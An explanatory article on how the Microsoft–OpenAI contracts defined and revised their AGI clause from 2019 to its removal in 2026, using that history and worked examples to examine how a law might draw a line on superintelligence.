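# How the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements defined AGI, and what they teach about a legal line on superintelligence

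## What the AGI clause was and why it matters for lawmakers

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI never used the clause, which dates from 2019. The companies changed it in 2023 and again in October 2025, then dropped it in April 2026.

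The clause matters to lawmakers because proposals to prohibit superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) run into the same difficulty. No agreed test measures general intelligence the way a radar gun measures speed, so someone has to examine a particular system and decide whether its abilities put it over the line. Billions of dollars depended on that decision for Microsoft and OpenAI, and they wrote the rule in three different ways over seven years before giving it up.

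### Money and computing in exchange for a licence

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that aimed to build AGI for the benefit of humanity. The work turned out to need a great deal of computing, and when OpenAI announced a new for-profit arm in March 2019, it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft had the money and Azure, its business of renting out computing power from its data centres.

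Microsoft was also anxious about Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing the two companies' ability to train AI models. GeekWire's January 2026 history of the partnership, which drew on more than 200 court documents, reports that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of backing OpenAI. Nadella and Scott went ahead with OpenAI. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion, and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune at the time described Microsoft as OpenAI's preferred partner for turning its work into products. Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January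 2023.

The deal combined several ordinary commercial terms, including an IP licence, which is permission to use someone else's intellectual property. OpenAI owned its models and the code that ran them, and the licence let Microsoft use both commercially. For most of the partnership Microsoft's rights were exclusive, so OpenAI could not grant the same rights to a competitor such as Amazon.

A revenue share is a percentage of one company's sales that it pays to another, and Microsoft and OpenAI each paid one to the other. Microsoft paid OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to reporting by The Information that The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* summarises. OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20 percent of its own revenue. Most of that payment would have ended when AGI arrived, as Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of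 concept and contract* explained in early 2026. OpenAI took in more than $20 billion in 2025, and 20 percent of that is roughly $4 billion a year.

In its broad form, cloud exclusivity meant that OpenAI could rent computing only from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The companies ended that requirement in January 2025, but a narrower restriction lasted until April 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) recounts. Under it, OpenAI could offer its application programming interface (API), which outside developers use to connect their software to the company's models, only on Azure, with few exceptions.

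A contractual trigger is an event that changes the parties' rights when it happens. The Reuters column gives two examples from other industries. An insurer can issue a catastrophe bond, whose buyers take on the risk of a hurricane or a flood in exchange for payments. Some early bonds had vague triggers, and after a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. Companies that buy biotechnology firms may also promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. Microsoft and OpenAI chose the arrival of AGI as their trigger, but no independent measurement shows when that has happened.

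The sums involved kept growing. Microsoft booked $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, including revenue share, in the three months to September 2026, according to *Microsoft-Aktie*, a December 2026 article on the German investors' site Aktiencheck. By then, the AGI clause no longer put any of that money at risk.

### The nonprofit board and the capped-profit company

The AGI clause fitted the unusual structure that OpenAI had set up a few months before Microsoft invested. In an ordinary business deal, it would look odd for a company's main backer to lose its rights just as the company succeeds.

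In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money and that OpenAI called "capped-profit". The original nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

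Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the company's duty to the charter ahead of their own returns, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Besides the cap on how much money investors could take out, the AGI clause limited which technology Microsoft, the largest investor, could use. OpenAI presented the two limits as a package. Its website said in 2023, as quoted by VentureBeat that November, that Microsoft had accepted capped equity along with a request to "leave AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". Once the board decided that OpenAI had attained AGI, Microsoft's licence and the other commercial terms would not cover the resulting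 system.

The cap may not have restrained anyone much. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email that it was "larger than 90% of public companies" and questioned whether it was either constraining or altruistic. She expected most of the money to come from Azure revenue. If she was right, the cap was unlikely ever to cost Microsoft much, and the AGI clause was the part of the arrangement that could.

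Microsoft had no seat on the board that would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but it could block a reorganisation of the company. Reorganisations and other major decisions needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of what investors had contributed.

The chain of companies later grew longer. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that, as of September 2025, the nonprofit owned a managing company that controlled the capped-profit business, and Microsoft held a minority economic interest in that business. The nonprofit's board still had the power to determine when OpenAI had attained AGI.

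That structure ended on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. Investors now hold conventional shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI had argued in May 2025 that the capped form made sense when a single dominant AGI effort seemed possible. It also promised that the nonprofit would stay in control, although the Foundation now owns only a minority of the shares, according to GeekWire. Microsoft held about 27 percent after the change, worth about $135 billion at the time.

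### The versions of the clause

The software developer Simon Willison compiled the clause's public wording on the day the clause ended. His *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) runs from the charter's definition to the final announcement. For the 2023 version, it relies on an account in The Information. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same account. The October 2025 terms come from OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same announcement in April 2026.

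| Version | Test | Decider | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | AGI falls outside Microsoft's licence |
| 2023 (press reports) | Can also generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft loses access to future models |
| October 2025 | AGI, on an unpublished definition | OpenAI declares, expert panel verifies | Exclusivity and revenue share end |
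| April 2026 | None | Nobody | None: fixed dates apply |

The consequence was already milder in the October 2025 version, which let Microsoft keep its licence to models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI. The April 2026 announcement does not mention AGI. Under its terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison reads those words as the end of the clause.

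The evidence behind the table is uneven because the contract was private and the companies disclosed it in pieces. The 36-page 2019 agreement became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The Verge reported its one-sentence definition of AGI, which nearly repeats the charter, in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). GeekWire cautions that the exhibits it read from the same case are a partial record, selected by Musk's side to support his claims. The profit figure for 2023 comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and the two companies had not disclosed the agreement itself when The Information described it in December 2024.

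A larger gap in the evidence, which no further disclosure could fill, is that OpenAI never declared AGI. No panel therefore examined a declaration, and Microsoft never had to decide whether to accept the result. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) says in its headline that the companies buried the contract for AGI before AGI had been created. The history is good evidence of how two well-informed parties drafted a line and why they kept redrafting it, but not of how a board or a panel would have behaved when judging a real system.

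The AGI clause is also a single case, and the parties to a contract have different incentives from developers bound by a statute. OpenAI stood to gain from crossing the line because that would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, whereas a developer under a prohibition would want to stay on the permitted side, or appear to. And when the clause became inconvenient, two chief executives could negotiate it away, which the subjects of a law cannot do.

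### Definition, evidence, decider, consequence

A rule of this kind has four parts. The definition states the property that matters, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The evidence is what someone would examine to judge whether a system has that property, such as test scores or profits. The decider is the person or body with the authority to make that judgment. The consequence is what changes after the decision. In the contract, a licence narrowed or payments stopped, whereas under a prohibition a developer would have to stop building or running the system.

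Microsoft and OpenAI changed these parts at different times. In 2023 they added a measure based on profit but left OpenAI's board to decide whether AGI had been reached. In October 2025 they agreed that outside experts would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and they reduced what Microsoft stood to lose from one.

Keeping the parts separate makes it easier to see what a given change can fix. The Reuters column asks what "most" means in the charter's test, a question about the definition that better drafting could answer. It also asks whether anyone could measure this before businesses had put the system to work. That is a question about evidence, and better wording would not settle it. It would trouble a legislature more than it troubled Microsoft, because a commercial partner can wait a few years for sales figures, whereas a law meant to prevent superintelligence has to work before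 the system is in use.

The expert panel illustrates the same point. It answered the complaint that OpenAI would be judging its own case, but as far as the public could tell, the companies had not improved the evidence the panel would rely on. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out in late 2025 that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* likewise found the procedure and the definition unclear.

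One clear use of naming who decides whether AGI has been reached is to separate a finding from an opinion. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", Microsoft's rights did not change, because his remark was not a declaration under a contract. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

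Under the October 2025 terms, which no longer applied, Brockman's opinion would have affected Microsoft only if OpenAI had formally declared AGI and the panel had verified the declaration. A law against superintelligence would need a similar way to verify a claim before acting on it, and it would have to work even when developers have strong reasons not to declare anything.

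## The 2019 agreement and OpenAI's board as judge

The definition of AGI in Microsoft's 2019 contract came from the charter OpenAI published on 9 April 2018, where it appears between dashes in the sentence that states OpenAI's mission. Willison found the same wording in an archived copy from March 2019, four months before the Microsoft deal.

The companies carried the charter's phrase into their agreement almost unchanged, and for four years, until they added a profit test in 2023, it was the only definition they are known to have had. A loose definition is adequate in a mission statement, where nobody loses money if two readers understand "most" differently, but in a contract one side may have to prove to the other that a particular piece of software meets the definition on a particular day.

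### The text of the agreement

The agreement became public in May 2026. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in The Verge's live blog of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

They quoted nothing else from it. Their post leaves open who determines that AGI exists and what the licence excludes. The website text from 2023, as VentureBeat quoted it, names the board as decider and puts AGI outside the licence. Neither source covers the standard for deciding that AGI exists, whether OpenAI must give Microsoft notice, how the companies would settle a dispute or which law governs the contract, so those four terms remain unknown. The two known points rest on OpenAI's summary of its own contract with Microsoft.

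The only visible change from the charter is that "systems" became "a system". A collection of specialised programs, one for translation and another for bookkeeping, could together satisfy the charter, while the contract seems to require a single system with all the necessary abilities. In practice the difference may be small, since a company can put a dozen specialised models behind one interface and sell them as one product. It is unclear whether the drafters meant anything by the singular.

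Fortune (2019), reporting the deal, described AGI differently, as an attempt to get computers to learn new skills and complete varied tasks as humans can. A system that learns quickly but does most jobs worse than the people who hold them might fit that description and fail the contract's test. Conversely, a system trained on one occupation after another might pass the test by beating humans at most work, but not fit the description because it could not pick up a new skill by itself. OpenAI has also used the term loosely. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economic value. It also refers to an ability, whereas the contract's "outperforms" could mean that the system must already be doing the work.

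### What the licence left out

When OpenAI announced the deal in July 2019, it wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and described a joint computing platform inside Azure that would "scale to AGI" (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft (2019) also presented the partnership as a way to power OpenAI's efforts to create AGI. Microsoft was therefore paying to help build something that its licence would not cover.

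How much Microsoft stood to lose depends on how one reads the exclusion. OpenAI's website, as quoted by VentureBeat, said Microsoft's terms applied only to "pre-AGI technology", which suggests that Microsoft would keep its rights to older models. But Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI, reported that the licence was supposed to expire once OpenAI achieved AGI.

Suppose Microsoft sells products built on four OpenAI models, and the board decides that a fifth model is AGI. If only the fifth model falls outside the licence, Microsoft can keep selling its products, although customers may leave for whoever offers the better model. If the whole licence expires, Microsoft has to withdraw those products. OpenAI's wording fits the first reading better, but the parts that the models share are harder to classify. The code and training methods behind the fourth model may also have been used to build the fifth,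 so they could count as pre-AGI technology or as part of the AGI system.

Timing would also have caused trouble. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (The Verge, 2026) includes an October 2020 text in which Altman told Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of its language model GPT-3 to use in Microsoft's own products. If the board had decided after such a delivery that the model was AGI, the companies would have had to work out what to do with Microsoft's copy. Lawmakers would face a more serious version of this problem, because declaring a system superintelligent does not bring back copies that its developer has already handed out.

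### Taking the definition apart

The definition has four elements, and reasonable people could disagree about each of them.

"Highly autonomous" has no natural cut-off. A system might prepare a company's accounts for a month without help but need a person to approve every payment. If approval takes ten minutes, the system is doing nearly all the work. But the company may require approval because the system occasionally does something disastrous, in which case the person's check matters more than how much work the system does alone. A developer could also restrict a capable system for safety reasons. The contract's definition leaves unclear whether to judge such a system as the developer runs it or as it would behave without the restrictions.

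"Outperforms humans" needs a comparison group. Most people cannot translate Portuguese, so even a mediocre translation program outperforms them. The sensible comparison is with professional translators, but that could mean the typical one, the best one, or one who uses AI. If it means translators who use AI, then once they adopt a system, it has to outperform people working with its help, and it may never do so.

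The phrase also leaves out cost and reliability, so whether a system outperforms people can depend on what one measures. A system might draft a better lease than a lawyer but use $900 of computing where the lawyer charges $300. A system can also make fewer mistakes than people and still lose more money. If human clerks make mistakes on 50 of every 1,000 invoices, and each mistake costs $100 to fix, the total is $5,000. A system might make only 10 mistakes on the same invoices, but if two of them each send $20,000 to the wrong account, they cost the business at least $40,000.

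**"Economically valuable work"** ordinarily means physical work as well as computer work, because people pay for building, nursing and cooking. Limiting the test to computer work would add a restriction that is not in the text. It is less clear whether unpaid work counts, since parents look after children without a wage and nannies are paid for the same tasks. Some paid work, such as singing at a wedding, is valuable partly because a human does it, and it is hard to say what outperforming the singer would involve.

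"Most" presumably means more than half, but the definition does not specify what to count, which could be distinct tasks, hours worked or wages paid. The same system could meet the definition by one of these measures and not by another.

### One system in an economy of four occupations

In an invented economy, 100 workers all work the same hours. Together they perform 100 distinct tasks and earn $6.7 million a year. A new AI system outperforms humans at every task that clerks and translators do, but at none that electricians or lawyers do.

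| Occupation | Distinct tasks | Workers | Wage per worker | Total wages | System outperforms humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 35 | 40 | $40,000 | $1.6 million | Yes |
| Translators | 25 | 12 | $50,000 | $0.6 million | Yes |
| Electricians | 25 | 36 | $75,000 | $2.7 million | No |
| Lawyers | 15 | 12 | $150,000 | $1.8 million | No |

The system is AGI if work is counted by tasks, because it outperforms humans at 60 out of 100. It passes narrowly if work is counted by hours, since clerks and translators make up 52 of the 100 workers. It clearly fails if work is counted by wages, because the work it does best earns $2.2 million of the $6.7 million, or 33 percent. Wages are arguably the closest match to "economically valuable", but the definition does not require that measure.

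Excluding physical work can reverse the answer again. Without the electricians, the remaining wages come to $4 million and the system's share rises to 55 percent, so the same system now passes even when wages are counted.

Another difficulty is that the price of work tends to fall once a machine can do it cheaply. Suppose a later version of the system also outperforms the lawyers. At the original wages, it now covers $4 million of the $6.7 million, or 60 percent, and passes with the electricians included. Businesses then adopt it, and competition pushes the price of clerical work, translation and legal work down to a tenth of what it was. If customers buy the same amount as before, they spend $0.4 million on those three kinds of work and still pay the electricians $2.7 million. Measured by what people currently pay, the system now outperforms humans at only 13 percent of economically valuable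 work, so it fails a test it passed before businesses adopted it.

That result depends on demand. If the lower price led customers to buy ten times as much, spending would return to $4 million and the system would pass again. So an assessor who uses current prices has to study customers as well as the AI.

The obvious solution is to value work at one year's prices, much as statisticians measure inflation against a fixed basket of goods. A contract could list the occupations of 2018, weight each by the wages paid that year and ignore later changes in price. But the list would become outdated as some occupations shrank for reasons other than AI and people took up work that did not exist in 2018. Comparing one system with people in hundreds of occupations would also require a lot of measurement. Microsoft and OpenAI had reason to choose different methods in a dispute. Current prices would favour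 Microsoft, because they would tend to make a widely used system look less like AGI, while OpenAI could point to the prices from before the system arrived.

A statute that used the charter's phrase would leave the same choices open. Its drafters could specify the comparison group, the weights and the year in a few extra sentences, but applying the definition would still require prices and accident records that appear only after deployment.

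### How the board got the job

OpenAI dealt with its vague definition of AGI by naming its board to apply it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says the board had sole authority to declare AGI. In 2023, scientists at Microsoft wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 model could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. Musk quoted them in a complaint, published by HackerNoon, alleging that OpenAI had already reached AGI. Neither the scientists' view nor Musk's could affect Microsoft's licence unless the board found that OpenAI had reached AGI.

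The idea that a small group should control the most powerful technology is older than OpenAI. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and that five people should decide how to use it for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. That November he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Both emails are among the trial exhibits that The Verge catalogued. The board's later power to determine when OpenAI had reached AGI resembles the November proposal, but it affected who could use a system commercially rather than whether anyone could release it.

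The founders also feared concentrated control. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Brockman and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". A voting board is one way to keep one person from holding that power. By August 2018 OpenAI had drafted a term sheet for investors under which the nonprofit's directors owed their duties "exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners" (the outside investors). The draft also warned investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI, and suggested they think of an investment as something like a donation.

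The public learned how this worked in practice largely through an argument about trust. In November 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told an audience that people could have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit than from a company controlled by one man, meaning Meta. Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI employee who worked with outside developers, responded by quoting OpenAI's page on its structure. VentureBeat then asked lawyers about the board's power to decide when OpenAI had attained AGI.

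Suzy Fulton, who provides legal services to technology startups, said it would be unusual in many circumstances for a board to make such a decision. She thought OpenAI's case was different because its directors owed their duty to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI. Anthony Casey, a professor at the University of Chicago Law School, also found it unusual for a board to decide something so operationally specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. Companies may reserve particular issues for their directors, and corporate law generally requires directors to oversee matters critical to the company's mission.

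Casey was more concerned about Microsoft's position. He said that other nonprofits with businesses, such as the Hershey Trust, own them outright, so no minority investor can object when the nonprofit puts its mission ahead of profit. OpenAI had taken on a very large outside investor. Casey said Microsoft might have agreed that the board owed it nothing, but that this did not sound like the way Microsoft would negotiate.

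### A duty to the mission and a stake in the answer

The best argument for making the nonprofit board the judge is that the alternatives in 2019 would have had good reason never to find that AGI had arrived. Directors of an ordinary company would have owed their duty to shareholders, and Microsoft was by far the largest outside investor. Microsoft itself would have had an even stronger reason. OpenAI's directors could in principle announce a finding that cost investors billions of dollars, because the investors had agreed that their interests would not come first.

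OpenAI tried to support that independence by keeping equity away from most directors. Altman told Musk in 2018 that he planned to take none and liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want equity if OpenAI was going to build something valuable that was not AGI, so whether a technology counted as AGI could affect the pay he wanted.

A board inside the organisation also had a practical advantage, because it could ask to see an unreleased model and talk to the people who had built it, whereas an outside judge would need OpenAI to grant rights of access.

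The argument against the board as judge is that it would be ruling on its own organisation's claim. The directors owed a duty to the nonprofit, which is different from being neutral between it and Microsoft. The nonprofit kept any profit above the investors' caps, so it could gain from ending Microsoft's rights. Directors acting in good faith towards the mission could therefore still have a financial reason to find that AGI had arrived. In November 2023, three of the six directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) were also senior figures at the company they would be judging.

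For much of the partnership, though, OpenAI was probably under pressure not to declare AGI, because it needed Microsoft's money and computers. Altman told the Financial Times that November that he hoped Microsoft would keep investing, since there was a lot of computing capacity to build "between here and AGI". An early declaration would have put OpenAI's main source of funds at risk. A constant bias is easier to correct for, but this one would have changed direction once OpenAI could do without Microsoft.

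OpenAI's own view of AGI gave the board even more discretion over timing. In a February 2023 blog post, the company described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If that is right, no model in a series of steadily improving ones would be the obvious one to declare AGI. The board could choose a convenient model and defend that choice about as well as any other.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, told VentureBeat that arguing over the board's size or diversity lent legitimacy to the claim that AGI was possible at all. This is a fair criticism of the publicity around AGI, but when a contract makes money depend on whether AGI exists, someone has to decide whether it does, even if AGI is impossible.

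The board also seems to have been poorly informed. The directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to testimony reported by GeekWire. McCauley called it extremely concerning that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge, and Toner said she was used to the board not being very informed. Altman said that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release. Missing a product launch is not the same as missing AGI, but directors who depend on management to tell them what the company has built cannot check management's claims about it. A regulator without a legal right to inspect systems would be in the same position.

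The board's independence faced a severe test the same month VentureBeat described its powers, although AGI was not the stated issue. On 17 November 2023 the directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of it minutes before he did. Employees threatened to resign, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. During negotiations over his return, Altman asked Nadella and Scott about possible new directors, and they rejected some. Scott gave one candidate a "strong strong no". By 21 November Altman was back and OpenAI had a new board. According to Fortune, Microsoft helped drive the push that restored him and led most of the old directors to resign.

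The directors could not sustain their decision to remove Altman when OpenAI's staff and its main investor, Microsoft, opposed it, even though Microsoft had no seat on the board. A declaration of AGI would have directly threatened Microsoft's licence, and if management had also opposed it, the directors would have faced much the same coalition.

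## The profit test of 2023

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, the two companies added a standard called "sufficient AGI" to the AGI clause in their agreement. A system would meet the standard once it could generate the maximum profits that OpenAI owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The public knows of this standard only through the press. The Information, a technology news site, described it in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which those investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

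*Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, published by The Decoder, summarises a second report by The Information, from June 2025. That report supplied the name "sufficient AGI", put Microsoft's part of the profits at $92 billion, and said Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether a system qualified. Wired also reported in mid-2025 that the test needed Microsoft's approval. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, on the science and technology site Futurism, repeats the $92 billion figure. Neither Landymore nor The Decoder names a person or document behind these later details, so they are weaker evidence than the December wording, which came from OpenAI's own papers.

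### The board's decision and Microsoft's approval

According to the June 2025 account, OpenAI's board still decided whether a system was sufficient AGI, but it could no longer choose by itself how to decide.

Once the companies had agreed on a method for estimating future profit, Microsoft might have had to accept a result it disliked. But the choice of method strongly affects the result, because the method fixes how many years to count and which costs to subtract. Microsoft could have delayed a finding of AGI for years by insisting on a short period, without disputing anything about the AI itself. It is unclear from the press accounts whether Microsoft could reject every method OpenAI proposed, or who would have broken a deadlock.

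They also disagree about whether the profit test was an extra condition for AGI or a separate test. In The Decoder's summary of the December 2024 report, a system had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also meet the profit figure. Landymore describes two declarations that OpenAI could choose between. Declaring AGI would end Microsoft's access to future products. Declaring sufficient AGI would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell through other cloud companies.

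If the profit figure was an extra condition, the 2023 agreement reduced the power of the board, which could no longer act on the charter's definition alone. If it was a separate route, the board kept its old power and gained a second one, which required Microsoft's approval and did Microsoft less harm. The words "only when" in the December report suggest an extra condition, while the separate name and milder consequence suggest a separate route. Nobody outside the companies can tell which reading is right without the text of the agreement.

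Microsoft might have kept the technology in either case. An unnamed source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, his lawyer Steven Molo said that the 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Molo had a reason to stress how much Microsoft received, since his client accused OpenAI of handing its work to a corporation.

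Microsoft seems to have felt less secure. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a person familiar with Microsoft's position welcomed the end of "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". The accounts are compatible if Microsoft feared losing only its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but the newspaper describes a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from the technology altogether.

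### The $92 billion in Microsoft's memo

Nadella's testimony on 11 May 2026 gave better evidence about the money, though not about AGI. Molo questioned him about a memo that Brad Smith had sent to Microsoft's board in January 2023. Smith projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the investment. A footnote added a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, as GeekWire reported from the court's audio stream. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the $92 billion as a goal in Microsoft's planning documents.

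The memo's term for the $92 billion was a "target redemption amount". Every investor had one, and it capped that investor's return.

A 20 percent increase raises $92 billion to about $110 billion. The increases compound, so a second raises the sum to about $132 billion, a third to $159 billion and a fourth to $191 billion. Luciano-Adams also mentions inflation adjustments, which would raise these figures further.

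The AGI test could have used sums other than Microsoft's target. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every investor's target. The table applies the same 20 percent increase to each sum, which is an assumption for the second and third rows.

| Profits owed to | 2023 terms | After one increase | After four increases |
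|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $92 billion | $110 billion | $191 billion |
| Earliest investors, including Microsoft | About $100 billion | $120 billion | $207 billion |
| All investors | $275 billion | $330 billion | $570 billion |

The $92 billion and $100 billion figures are reasonably consistent. If the larger sum includes the smaller, about $8 billion remains for other early investors. One was the University of Michigan, which invested $20 million and had a target of $2 billion, according to Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*.

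Suppose the AGI threshold followed Microsoft's target, rising by 20 percent a year. A system able to generate $120 billion in profits would have qualified as AGI after the first increase, when the threshold was $110 billion, but not a year later, when it was $132 billion. An annual increase makes sense for investors, who want compensation for waiting, but in a definition of AGI it means that a system can stop qualifying without becoming any less capable.

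Probably only the first increase took effect, because the October 2025 restructuring removed the caps on returns. A threshold defined as the most that investors could receive would then have had no set amount.

No public document confirms that the AGI threshold followed Microsoft's target. In press accounts of Nadella's testimony, the memo concerns Microsoft's return, and nobody connects the figure to a definition of AGI. But the indirect evidence is fairly strong. The Information had tied sufficient AGI to $92 billion eleven months before Molo produced the memo with the same figure. It had also reported that the threshold had risen since 2023, which is consistent with a 20 percent increase in 2025.

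It is still unclear whether the test used Microsoft's target, the total for the earliest investors or the total for everyone. A system able to generate $150 billion would have met the 2023 figures for Microsoft and for the earliest investors, but fallen far short of $275 billion.

### Being able to earn the money and having earned it

Many readers took the test to mean that OpenAI had to make $100 billion. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, written without access to the original report, assumed this meant $100 billion every year. Since OpenAI had never made a profit, the article concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever".

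The reported wording is easier to satisfy. The $100 billion was a total, and a system only needed the ability to generate it. Landymore and The Decoder both stress that OpenAI did not have to make the money first. The board could therefore have declared sufficient AGI while the company was still losing money, if it had a forecast based on a method Microsoft had approved.

A test of profit earned would have required an audit instead. Accountants would subtract OpenAI's costs from its revenue, which involves a lot of judgment. They would have to divide the cost of a data centre among all the models that use it, and decide whether to count the failed experiments that led to a new model as part of its cost. They would also have to decide how to treat the cost of serving free users, some of whom later become paying customers.

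A large revenue figure can reveal little about profit. For example, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year. Microsoft did not disclose how much of this revenue was profit, as Prior (2026) points out in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

Auditors would also have had to examine the prices the two companies charged each other. Until January 2025, OpenAI had to rent its computing from Microsoft. A higher cloud bill would have reduced OpenAI's profit, increased Microsoft's and left OpenAI further from the AGI threshold, even if the technology stayed the same. The auditors would have needed a rule for deciding what price was fair.

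A profit forecast depends on the answers to all these questions about costs, and to several more about the future. Suppose OpenAI expects a new model to bring in $60 billion a year and cost $50 billion a year to run and sell. The profit is $10 billion a year, so the model generates $100 billion in ten years. Then a competitor releases something similar, and OpenAI has to cut its price by 10 percent to keep the same customers. Revenue falls to $54 billion a year and profit to $4 billion, so the model now needs 25 years to generate $100 billion.

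The revenue share matters even more. OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, which would be $12 billion on revenue of $60 billion. If the $50 billion of costs leaves out that payment, subtracting it turns a yearly profit of $10 billion into a loss of $2 billion. The companies would have had good reason to disagree about whether to subtract it, with OpenAI favoring the higher profit figure.

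None of the press accounts mentions a time limit. Without one, almost any product with a steady profit would eventually qualify, since $1 billion a year adds up to $100 billion in a century. The companies would also have had to decide whether money in ten years counts as much as money today. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year would value ten annual payments of $10 billion at about $61 billion today, so the model in the example would fail the test even before its competitor arrived.

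The companies chose a forecast over an audit, and gave Microsoft a say in how to make it. A forecast can be ready in time for a board that wants to act when AGI arrives, but two competent analysts can disagree about it by a factor of two or more. An audit can rely on records, but would come years too late.

### Profit as a stand-in for ability

Profit was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property a rule is about. Companies already count their profits, but nobody has counted how much of the world's work an AI system does better than people. A proxy is useful only while it tracks the property it replaces, and profit can be high when a system's ability is limited or low when its ability is great.

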